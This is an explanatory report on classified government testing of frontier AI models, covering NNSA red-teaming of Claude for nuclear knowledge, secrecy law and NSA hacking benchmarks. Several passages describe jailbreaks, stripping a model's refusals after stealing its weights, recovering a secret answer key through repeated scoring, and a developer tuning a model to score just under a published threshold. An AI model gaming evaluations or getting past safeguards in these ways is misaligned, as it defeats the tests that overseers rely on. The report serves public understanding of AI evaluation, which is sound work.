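# Classified testing of frontier AI by national laboratories and security agencies

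## What classified AI testing is and who does it

In classified testing, government experts question or attack an advanced AI model under secrecy law, and the public may not see the questions, scoring or results. In April 2024, the AI company Anthropic began letting specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, test whether its model Claude 3 Sonnet would help someone make a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the company believed this was the first use of a model of this class in a top secret environment. It relied on its partnership with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. By November 2024, the NNSA had moved on to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run through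 the following February.

The specialists were "red teaming" the model, which means they tried to break it as a hostile user would. Anthropic's own staff could have asked much the same questions, but they would have had trouble judging the answers. If a model writes three confident paragraphs on how to shape an explosive charge, somebody has to judge whether they are right or contain an error that would delay a bomb-maker by two years. The people with that expertise work for the government and may not discuss it. Anthropic says it brought in the NNSA because nuclear weapons information is sensitive.

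Anthropic did not publish what the pilot found, though it told Axios that it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The public learned who tested which models and roughly why, but not how the models performed. That leaves two questions, which underlie most disputes about classified testing. What does secret testing add to what a model's developer and outside researchers can learn in the open? And how do the findings reach people without clearances, such as the company's engineers, civilian regulators, legislators and the public?

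### What the tests measure

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models soon lose this label, and Claude 3 Sonnet no longer qualifies. Frontier models need testing because they are general-purpose. Nobody trained Claude to advise on weapons, but a model that learns from an enormous body of text also learns physics, chemistry and programming, and its developer can find out how much only by testing it.

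A capability test measures what a model can do. The good-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing institutes, describes one form, expert capability assessment, in which specialists judge whether a system performs specialised tasks at a professional level. The network treats propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as a separate measurement. The NNSA's pilot seems to have involved both, since whether Claude gives away dangerous information depends on what it knows and whether it refuses.

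Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with a model than with other available means. A model that recites a physics textbook gives almost no uplift to anyone near a library. One that can explain why a particular design keeps failing might give a great deal. The direct way to measure it is a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with a "status quo" such as an internet search, and the researchers compare how far each group gets. For nuclear weapons nobody can run the real task, so testers fall back on pieces of it or on expert judgement. The comparison also shifts under them, because the free tools that everybody already has keep improving. Methods are still unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the US Commerce Department, released the first public draft of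 its guidance only on 24 November 2026, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that the federal government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence". Some experts find it more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.)

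Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to prevent harmful use of a capable model, such as training it to refuse, filtering conversations and closing accounts. The NNSA's work with Claude led to one such safeguard, a classifier that Anthropic built with the agency and the Energy Department's laboratories. The classifier is a second AI system that sorts conversations, much as a spam filter sorts email, to pick out worrying exchanges about nuclear weapons. On a few hundred artificial test prompts, it caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms. In real use, however, Anthropic found that it flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East.

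Testers often want a model with its safeguards removed, so that it answers everything it can. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that question but reveals little about what the model knows. A user may get past the refusal with a clever enough prompt (a "jailbreak"), and a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can remove the refusals altogether. Testing the model without safeguards gives a rough upper limit on the danger, while testing the finished product shows what an ordinary user would encounter. The results can differ greatly, so a finding that a model "passed" means little unless readers know which version was tested. Axios did not report which version the NNSA had in 2024.

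Developers and regulators can use such results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for releasing a model might claim that the model would give weapon builders no real help, or that it could help them but its safeguards prevent this. When the test results supporting that claim are secret, readers without access to them have to take the support on trust.

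### Who may see the questions

A clearance is official permission to see secret information up to a given level, if the person's work requires it. The US government grants one after investigating the person's background. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear weapons information, which falls under a separate secrecy law.

The phrase "if their work requires it" in that definition is the need-to-know rule. To see a Top Secret file, a person needs a Top Secret clearance, and whoever controls the information must also agree that the person needs it for their job. A codebreaker therefore has no claim to see warhead designs. In AI testing, one group of cleared people may know how a model did on nuclear questions and another how it did on hacking, with few or none who know both.

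Secret work also needs a secure facility, which is a room, building or computer network that the government has approved for that level of secrecy, with controlled entry and no open connection to the internet. A weapons expert cannot type a real question into a company's public website, because the question alone might reveal what weapons designers care about. So the company, or a cloud provider with approved machines, sets up the model in a secure facility, and the prompts and answers stay there. The computing power in these facilities also limits the work. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for providing national security agencies with enough computing power, including an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

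### The American testers

The NNSA maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works to stop nuclear weapons and materials from spreading. Of its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, with its main site in New Mexico, engineers most of the other parts of a weapon. According to the Department of Energy's undated web page *AI*, the department leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk through the NNSA, and coordinates federal assessments of chemical and biological threats.

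The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence, breaks codes and protects the government's secret systems, which makes it the natural choice to judge whether a model can hack. Since June 2026 its director has decided which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking ability is above a classified threshold. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme and that its deputy director would not identify the companies taking part.

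The Commerce Department's testing centre, part of NIST, leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security and makes voluntary agreements with developers. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now listed on its web page as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its stated focus is cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not included, presumably because the NNSA handles them. The centre also works with the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies on test methods and evaluations.

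### From the 2023 order to the 2026 orders

Most of these arrangements rest on presidential documents, which a later president can cancel at will. Several have already gone.

- **30 October 2023.** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. MeriTalk, a trade outlet covering government technology, traces the AI Safety Institute to this order.
- **October 2024.** Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). It directs the NNSA to lead the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, as set out in the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).
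- **20 January 2025.** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on the first day of the new term.
- **June 2025.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- **2 June 2026.** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for secret tests of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for developers.
- **5 June 2026.** Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25. In Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) the change reads as a move from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

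NSPM-11 made the NNSA's position less clear. NSM-25 had named the agency as the lead tester for nuclear risk. NSPM-11 cancelled that memorandum along with its "associated guidance", and its published text mentions neither the NNSA nor the danger of a commercial model helping someone build a bomb. It gives the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to produce standard test methods at suitable classification levels. It also provides for a classified annex, which may well settle the NNSA's role. The Energy Department's web page still gives the NNSA the lead, so the role may have continued after NSM-25 was cancelled, or the page may be out of date.

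### Testing and regulating

A testing body gathers information but, unlike a regulator, cannot require or forbid anything. A company may not enrich uranium, for example, without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian US agency that regulates nuclear plants and materials. No federal agency has that kind of power over the release of AI models in general, and Trump deliberately avoided creating it in his June 2026 order. Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading the testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Developers who choose to take part can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order gives the NSA no means of stopping a release because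 of what it finds.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps that the government's voluntary framework could leave: a major developer may decline to join, the criteria may cover too few models, or 30 days may be too short. Outsiders have had little chance to check for these gaps. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not yet released it.

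California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The states can penalise a company that breaks these laws, but few state officials hold the clearances needed to read a weapons laboratory's report on the same company's model.

The US government can also forbid access to AI models by other routes. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought that the department was most likely using export control law, which had never been used to control access to an AI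 model. The same department houses CAISI, which tests models only with the developer's agreement.

The evidence behind the letter was disputed from the start. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown the government a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws, all of which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The controls ended on 30 June, after what Lutnick described as two weeks of work with the company, and Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 had been restored. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear, and criticized the letter for giving no standard for judging a model.

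## Why some AI tests have to be secret

American law makes information secret in two ways, and either can apply to an AI test. An executive order covers most government secrets, including what the NSA knows about breaking into computers. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons information, and it is broader because it can cover information that a private person works out alone.

### Secrecy by order and secrecy by statute

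US officials classify most secrets under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Information becomes secret under the order only when an authorised official decides to classify it. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must also fall into one of eight subject areas. The official must be able to describe how its release could damage national security, and the degree of damage determines whether it is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The classification has an end date, normally within 25 years, and an official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified. A later president can replace the order, as Obama replaced one from 1995, but the Energy Department's regulations still cited Obama's order in July 2026.

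Congress set the secrecy rule for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act's definition of Restricted Data, reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition applies no matter who produced the data. On the usual reading, a physicist who works out a warhead detail at home has produced Restricted Data without ever seeing a government file, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

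The Energy Department's rules are less sweeping than "all data" suggests. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, treats new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data as secret until the director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it. The director weighs, among other things, whether the information is so widely known that calling it secret would discredit the classification system, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist build a weapon, and how the public would benefit from it. Basic physics and chemistry and the general effects of nuclear explosions are presumed open, while detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret. The properties of materials under the conditions inside a nuclear explosion are also presumed secret if they are useful mainly to weapons designers. Restricted Data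 stays secret until someone with the authority declassifies it.

The Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule in May under which these regulations would lapse in July 2031 unless the department extends them. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless it drew significant objections. The definition in the Act would remain in force either way.

The Act also has a lesser category, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which PolicyRisk lists as a separate regime with its own section and regulations. It covers certain unclassified government information, such as security plans for plants that handle weapons material, whose release could make theft, sabotage or illegal bomb-making much more likely. Nobody needs a clearance to see it, but officials may share it only with people who need it for their work. A test of whether a model could help someone steal from a nuclear site might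 therefore contain no classified facts and still be unfit to publish.

### What an answer key gives away

When a laboratory tests a model on nuclear weapon design, the graders must know the right answers, and for the most important questions those answers are Restricted Data. The laboratory can use graders with security clearances, but publishing the answers would still reveal sensitive information. Books, websites and declassified reports contain many claims about how weapons work, and outsiders often can't tell which are right unless they have an answer key to check them against.

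If a reader sees the answer key to a test of 200 questions with four options each, and had thought all four equally likely, each answer gives them log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question). The whole key gives them 400 bits, which is the maximum. For a reader who is already 90% sure of one option and splits the rest evenly among the others, learning the answer gives only about 0.6 bits on average. Bits measure how much doubt the key removes, not how useful the answers are. For a weapons programme choosing between four approaches, three of which would waste two years, two bits could be very valuable.

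Publishing the questions and the score doesn't keep the key secret if anyone can use the model. If the laboratory reports that a public model got all 200 questions right, any reader can put the same questions to the model and copy down something close to the key. If the score was 190 and the reader gets the same answers as the laboratory, the reader still gains about 330 of the 400 bits, because the key must differ from the model's answers in exactly ten places. A service that scored anyone's answers would be worse. A user could start with guesses, change one answer at a time, watch the total, and recover the entire key in at most 401 submissions.

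Testers also keep the questions secret. Publishing only a score reveals far less, but it would still help a would-be bomb-maker choose which model to ask, which is a reason to publish nothing. Developers can use public question sets instead, though these also have limits.

Government experts can't publicly mark a model's answers about nuclear weapons. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data* forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on the accuracy or secrecy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, on the grounds that a comment can do more damage by confirming the information. A leak does not automatically end the secrecy. Outside researchers can therefore discuss a chatbot's answer about warheads but can't tell whether it is right, and weapons designers who can tell are not allowed to say, even if the model took the passage from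 a library book. Other secrets get similar treatment. The White House order of 2009 lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself secret.

### Public facts that are secret together

Facts that are harmless on their own can become secret when combined. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an official may classify a document by "association" when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a particular way, make a classified statement. An official may also classify by "compilation" when a large number of often similar items gain value from their selection, arrangement or completeness. Executive Order 13526 also has a compilation rule for secrets outside the nuclear field.

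Language models make these rules matter more, because they are good at gathering and arranging scattered material. A tester who checked each answer separately might find nothing secret in fifty of them and miss that they together reveal a design. Likewise, even if each of the 200 test questions could be published on its own, the full set might show which problems the weapons laboratories consider hard.

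The government took this argument to court in 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees for a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, the government accepted that the science was in the public domain but objected to "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction that stopped *The Progressive* from publishing. That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing much of the same material. The government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it, and the magazine ran the article in November. This was the doctrine's only test in court, and the preliminary order does not bind other judges.

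### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton University, see a high chance that a developer would be liable for communicating Restricted Data if its model combined public sources into instructions for a weapon, much as Morland did. In their view, an open-weight model might itself be secret from the moment training put retrievable nuclear information into it, because anyone can download the model and strip out its filters. With a closed model, which runs on the developer's machines behind filters, perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

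Liability also depends on state of mind. The Act punishes a person who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. In the *Progressive* case, Warren appears to have inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could reason the same way about AI developers, especially those that have publicly warned that their models may soon pose nuclear risks. That would be perverse, since it would favour companies that never looked for such risks.

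Under the Energy Department's rules, a developer could argue that a chatbot's answer to a customer is not Restricted Data until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy classifies it. Only those two officials may classify information that private parties generated outside a government contract, and they must do so in writing and publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. (The department has used this power on a privately developed laser method of enriching uranium.) The government could reply that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data counts as secret in the meantime. It is also unclear who "generated" the answer. The rules apply to persons, including companies, but not to models, so it would have to be the developer or the customer who typed the question. Answers that a model gives during an NNSA test raise less difficulty, because the company is arguably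 producing them for the government.

On paper, a developer who suspects a problem has fairly clear duties. Anyone who wants to release material that may contain Restricted Data must first have the Energy Department review it, and must protect it at the highest classification level that might apply until the review is done. If existing guides don't settle a classifier's question, the Office of Classification has 30 days to determine whether the information is already classified and 90 days to rule on anything new.

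A chatbot answers in seconds, so its developer cannot send every physics answer to the Department of Energy for review, as an author might with a book manuscript. The developer can block answers that may contain Restricted Data, secure the records of any that got through, and notify the department. Even showing a worrying transcript to colleagues for a second opinion might count as communicating Restricted Data. If the government suspects a leak, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena the developer, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the Atomic Energy Act. Zhang and Henderson want officials to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them, since private conversations with the government may work for a few big companies but not for smaller ones.

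The First Amendment limits the government's power to classify AI research. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that it probably protects a model's algorithms and the text it generates, but not its weights. They regard the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but they also consider such classification a classic "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Judge Robert Warren allowed one in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It is unclear whether a judge would do the same for text generated by an AI model.

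### If the science is old, what is left to protect?

Scientists recognised nuclear fission in open research in 1938 and 1939, before wartime controls, as FAS's *Security Classification of Information* recounts. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information and concluded that "almost any intelligent person could". The government classified his work anyway. Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether restricting information is still the right tool.

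There is also reason to suspect that officials classify too much in general. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, officials applied existing secrecy rulings to new material 49 million times in 2017. Nobody has published a government-wide count since, because the agencies' data were poor.

The reply is that a secret answer key protects confirmation that the physics is right, more than the physics itself. Phillips had a design, but an amateur has no easy way to learn whether such a design would work, and a marked test from a weapons laboratory could settle the question. Old information can still be sensitive, since a correct statement about how plutonium behaves is as useful to a new weapons programme today as it was in 1950. This is a good argument for hiding the key and the detailed questions, but a weak one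 for hiding questions on basic physics, which the department's own rules presume open, or claims that any competent specialist would recognise as true.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the industry body for frontier AI companies, contains a different objection, that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting nuclear material, not knowledge. This is persuasive for a terrorist group but less so for a government with its own enrichment plant, and enriching uranium also takes secret knowledge. The Forum's experts found weapons risks hard to assess without highly classified information, so they turned to the security of civilian sites and materials, but much of the critical information there is also sensitive or classified.

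### Why hacking tests are secret

Hacking tests need no secret answer key, because testers can see whether an attack on a test computer worked. Executive Order 13526 covers only government information, so a company that tests its own model for hacking can generally publish what it finds. The White House order of June 2026 still directs officials to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for hacking abilities.

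One reason is that the best test of whether a model can break into real software is real software with a hole in it. Publicly known holes make a poor test, since the model may have read about them in training. An agency that knows of unpatched flaws can set a harder exam, but publishing that exam would hand the flaws to every attacker before the manufacturer had fixed them. If the agency uses a flaw for its own spying, it would also lose its way in. A former official had losses like this in mind in July 2026, when DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported a warning that reckless declassification could mean "blowing up cyber exploits". (An exploit is a working method of attack.)

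A hacking test also reveals information about the agency that wrote it. The test's targets suggest which systems the agency can break into or worries about, and human scores included for comparison with the model's show how skilled the agency's own staff are. If the government published the threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just under it.

Secrets about software flaws lose their value much faster than nuclear secrets. Once a manufacturer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, an agency has less reason to hide a test question based on it, and could in principle release old tests. But under Executive Order 13526, if an official can't settle on an earlier date, the default is to declassify the information after ten years, when hardly anyone will still be using the software or the model.

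## How national laboratories test models for nuclear and radiological knowledge

The best documented classified test of an AI model is the NNSA's work with Anthropic, which began in April 2024 and whose steps are each outlined in public accounts. A memorandum that President Biden signed that October describes how the government intended such tests to work for other developers' models.

The testers look for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atoms, and much of its design is Restricted Data. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Building one takes far less secret science, and the harder problems are getting the material and handling it.

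### Agreement and installation

Anthropic took part voluntarily. It told Axios the pilot's start and end dates and which models were involved, but not the terms, so outsiders can't tell who paid, who keeps the transcripts, or whether the NNSA may ask the company to delay a model. The NNSA's statement came from Wendin Smith, who led its counterterrorism and counterproliferation work. That suggests this part of the agency was responsible for the testing, though it would still need weapons designers to judge the hardest answers.

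Anthropic then had to install Claude in the top secret environment, with help from Amazon's cloud business. The public account leaves out how the model's weights got there, who could copy them, and whether any of Anthropic's engineers could read the prompts.

The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, called for "technical and legal tooling" to move government, open-weight and proprietary models quickly and securely into the NNSA's test facilities. A laboratory can download an open-weight model, even if a foreign company made it. A proprietary model is a valuable trade secret, so before handing over the weights, its developer will want a contract on who may copy them.

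### Questions and scoring

According to Anthropic, NNSA staff red teamed Claude for about a year. Anthropic also thanks the Energy Department's national laboratories but does not name any. Its account does not include the number of experts, their questions or the scores they gave.

Biden's memorandum gives the fullest public description of what such a test should contain. The Energy Department was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, and to use Restricted Data and secret threat information in them. Threat information is intelligence about what particular groups or governments are trying to do. Testers can use it to ask the questions a real adversary would ask when stuck. The White House also wanted automated evaluations that the department would update regularly, and an interface for red teaming models by hand.

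An automated evaluation is a fixed set of questions that a computer gives the model and marks against an answer key. A laboratory can run it overnight on each new version and compare the scores. A human expert can do things a fixed list can't, such as splitting a refused question into three harmless-looking pieces, or showing the model a flawed plan and asking what is wrong with it. However, expert testing takes up the time of a small number of specialists, and two experts may mark the same answer differently.

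The memorandum called for testing the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that could improve its performance. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower body of material. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with the skill and computing power can fine-tune them. A model fine-tuned on classified weapons reports might do very well, but a terrorist couldn't build that model, so a realistic test would presumably use only material that an outsider could find.

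The NNSA's scores are not public. The nearest public example of scoring comes from OpenAI, which tested its o1 model on nuclear and radiological topics in 2024 using unclassified material. OpenAI gave nine specialists a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also used two multiple-choice tests. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering topics relevant to the spread of weapons, including enrichment technology, the theft of radioactive material and weapons physics. OpenAI reported that the released version of o1 outperformed its older GPT-4o by 20% on this test. The second had 87 questions that required expert and "tacit" knowledge, which practitioners have but rarely write down.

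Tests of this size are noisy, and the NNSA's automated ones would be too unless they are much longer. If a model can answer about 70% of such questions, its score on a 222-question test will fall within about six percentage points of that 95% of the time. On an 87-question test the margin is about ten points, so a modest improvement from one model to the next could go undetected. Multiple-choice questions also show the model the right answer among the options, which is help a bomb-maker wouldn't have. OpenAI acknowledged that a full assessment would need the Department of Energy, since its own testers had used no classified information.

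### Feedback and the next model

The NNSA can't send Anthropic corrections to its models' answers, because the corrections would be secret too. Anthropic says it instead received "a carefully curated set of nuclear risk indicators" based on the agency's red teaming. The indicators help distinguish conversations about building weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote them at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and the company used them to build its nuclear classifier. Anthropic has also said that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

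Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, eight months before the pilot was due to end, so the public could use the model while weapons experts were still testing it. Anything the experts found could improve safeguards and later models, but it came too late to affect the decision to release that one.

Biden's memorandum would have sped this up by requiring the Energy Department to finish its initial evaluation within 30 days of the NNSA's receiving a model at a suitable classification level. The 30 days started on receipt, so they didn't include the time needed for installation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, 42 days later. Within that period, a 30-day evaluation would have left only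 twelve days to install the model in a classified facility, review the findings and act on them.

Models also change while the testers work. Anthropic saves several snapshots of a model during training. For its slower chemical and biological tests, which involve human experts, it used an earlier snapshot without safeguards and relied partly on automated tests to show that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model. The NNSA could do the same with nuclear questions, having its experts test one snapshot and running the automated set on the rest, but public sources don't show whether it does.

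### Nuclear testing in the 2026 system cards

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported that outside groups, including government organisations, had tested the model in several risk areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It said it had used the results in its overall risk assessment. The passage is one short paragraph and includes no results or agency names. The card has long sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons.

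Those sections show how much a developer can publish about a dangerous subject. Two specialists in chemical weapons questioned the model, and Anthropic summarised their findings. Anthropic also ran a trial in which people with biology doctorates used the model to help them plan a catastrophe. All of their plans had critical flaws, whereas experts consistently produced largely workable ones. Anthropic then gave its conclusions on four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Nuclear weapons are not among the four, so a reader can't tell whether the weapons laboratories had a finding, or where it would have entered the assessment.

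OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, is organised around three tracked categories: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has no section on nuclear or radiological testing. For biology, OpenAI compared its models' scores with those of human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, scored 55.5% on a set of virology problems on which about 31% would beat four in five expert virologists.

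Secrecy law can't fully explain the gap, because OpenAI published nuclear scores for o1 in 2024 and could have run the same unclassified questions again. The developers may have decided that bomb-makers are held back by a lack of material rather than knowledge, as the experts convened by their industry body argued. They may also prefer to leave the subject to the NNSA. The lack of nuclear results in a system card is weak evidence that no testing took place, since the agency could have tested both models without telling anyone outside.

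### The task that Biden set and Trump cancelled

NSM-25 divided the testing by subject. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and the White House expressly left nuclear risk to the Energy Department. Counting from 24 October 2024, the department had these deadlines:

- **21 February 2025.** Seek to develop the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk.
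- **22 April 2025.** Use that ability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, under the 30-day limit.
- **21 July 2025, and at least once a year after that.** Send the President a summary of each evaluation, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting (including any leak of Restricted Data), and a statement on whether the test methods were good enough.

The Energy Department also had to share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The memorandum required the department only to "seek to develop" nuclear tests, whereas the NSA had to "develop" its hacking tests. It also told the department to set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests.

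President Trump cancelled all of this on 5 June 2026, about six weeks before the second yearly report was due. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objected to the loss of a framework that had accompanied NSM-25 and banned some government uses of AI. Its complaint was about civil liberties and did not mention the nuclear testing that the same sentence of the memorandum cancelled.

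NSPM-11, the replacement, tells the Energy Secretary to help plan secure computing facilities, apply AI to national security missions, and join the NSA and others in partnerships with willing companies. Those partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, which is as close as the public text comes to the NNSA's old task. But their stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft and from "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. A broad reading might allow nuclear testing. The Energy Secretary is also not among the officials whom Trump told to write standard test methods.

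### Whether the testing continues

The NNSA probably doesn't need a presidential memorandum to test a willing company's model. Such memoranda mostly direct agencies in using powers that Congress has already given them, and Trump's contains a standard clause preserving each department's legal authority. The NNSA's work with Anthropic also started six months before NSM-25, and it continued after Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025. Anthropic was still describing the evaluations as current after a full year of red teaming. The obligation to test ended in June 2026, so unless a classified document provides otherwise, the NNSA can now take longer than 30 days, skip the yearly report or stop testing altogether without breaking any instruction.

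There is little public evidence of what has happened since. A Department of Energy web page still gives the NNSA the lead, but the only date on it, next to a blog entry, is 3 June 2025, a year before the rescission. The classified annex to Trump's memorandum was due by 3 September 2026.

Los Alamos uses OpenAI's models for research, which is not in itself evidence that it tests them. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025) announced that the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's reasoning models. Scientists from all three weapons laboratories share the machine, and its planned work includes studying how plutonium ages. These scientists question the model to learn the answers, whereas a tester usually asks questions whose answers the laboratory already knows, marks the replies, and judges what an outsider could do with them.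 The NNSA also mentioned earlier projects in which Los Alamos and OpenAI assessed the reasoning of the company's models, and those sound much more like tests.

Daily use may still teach the laboratories what a test misses. A physicist who works with a model for six months will learn where it is reliable and where it gives confident but unfounded answers, although nobody turns that experience into a score or compares it with what a person could do without the model. Using the models also makes the agency a customer of a company whose models it may have to judge. The Department of Energy hopes that AI will help speed up the design and manufacture of warheads, so its own weapons designers want an ability that ought to alarm its testers.

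Funding for the testing is hard to trace. Neither Anthropic nor the department states the cost in its public account, and a president can order tests but can't appropriate funds for them.

Congress could write the testing into law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them, and a later president couldn't cancel the programme by signing a memorandum. The programme would cover far more than nuclear weapons, including the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and it would make the department closer to a regulator than the NNSA has been in its work with Anthropic. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if the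 present Congress doesn't pass it.

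## How the National Security Agency tests models for hacking ability

In Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, President Trump told the NSA to measure how well AI models can hack. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, contains the procedure, and officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up. On 5 June, Trump cancelled the memorandum that had told the Energy Department to test models for nuclear knowledge.

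The Treasury Secretary, the NSA director (acting for the Defense Secretary) and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, share the work. They must consult NIST, the parent of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that Trump chose an intelligence agency to lead the evaluation of commercial AI. Federal agencies typically let the public comment on a new standard before adopting it, but nobody outside government can comment on a secret one.

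### From benchmark to trusted partners

The procedure begins with a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests that lets officials compare models. The tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities", which the order does not define. Public tests suggest what the phrase might include. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, it distinguished between discovering flaws in software, exploiting them, and "agentic hacking", in which a model carries out several stages of an attack. A model may be much better at one of these than another, and a model that is good only at finding flaws also helps defenders. Whoever writes the benchmark decides which ability counts most.

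Officials then set a threshold. Scores vary from run to run, so a model near the threshold can fall on either side of it by chance. If the threshold were 50 tasks out of 100, a model that solves 45% of such tasks on average would still reach it nearly one time in five. The score also depends on the testers' effort, since a model usually solves more tasks with better tools and more attempts.

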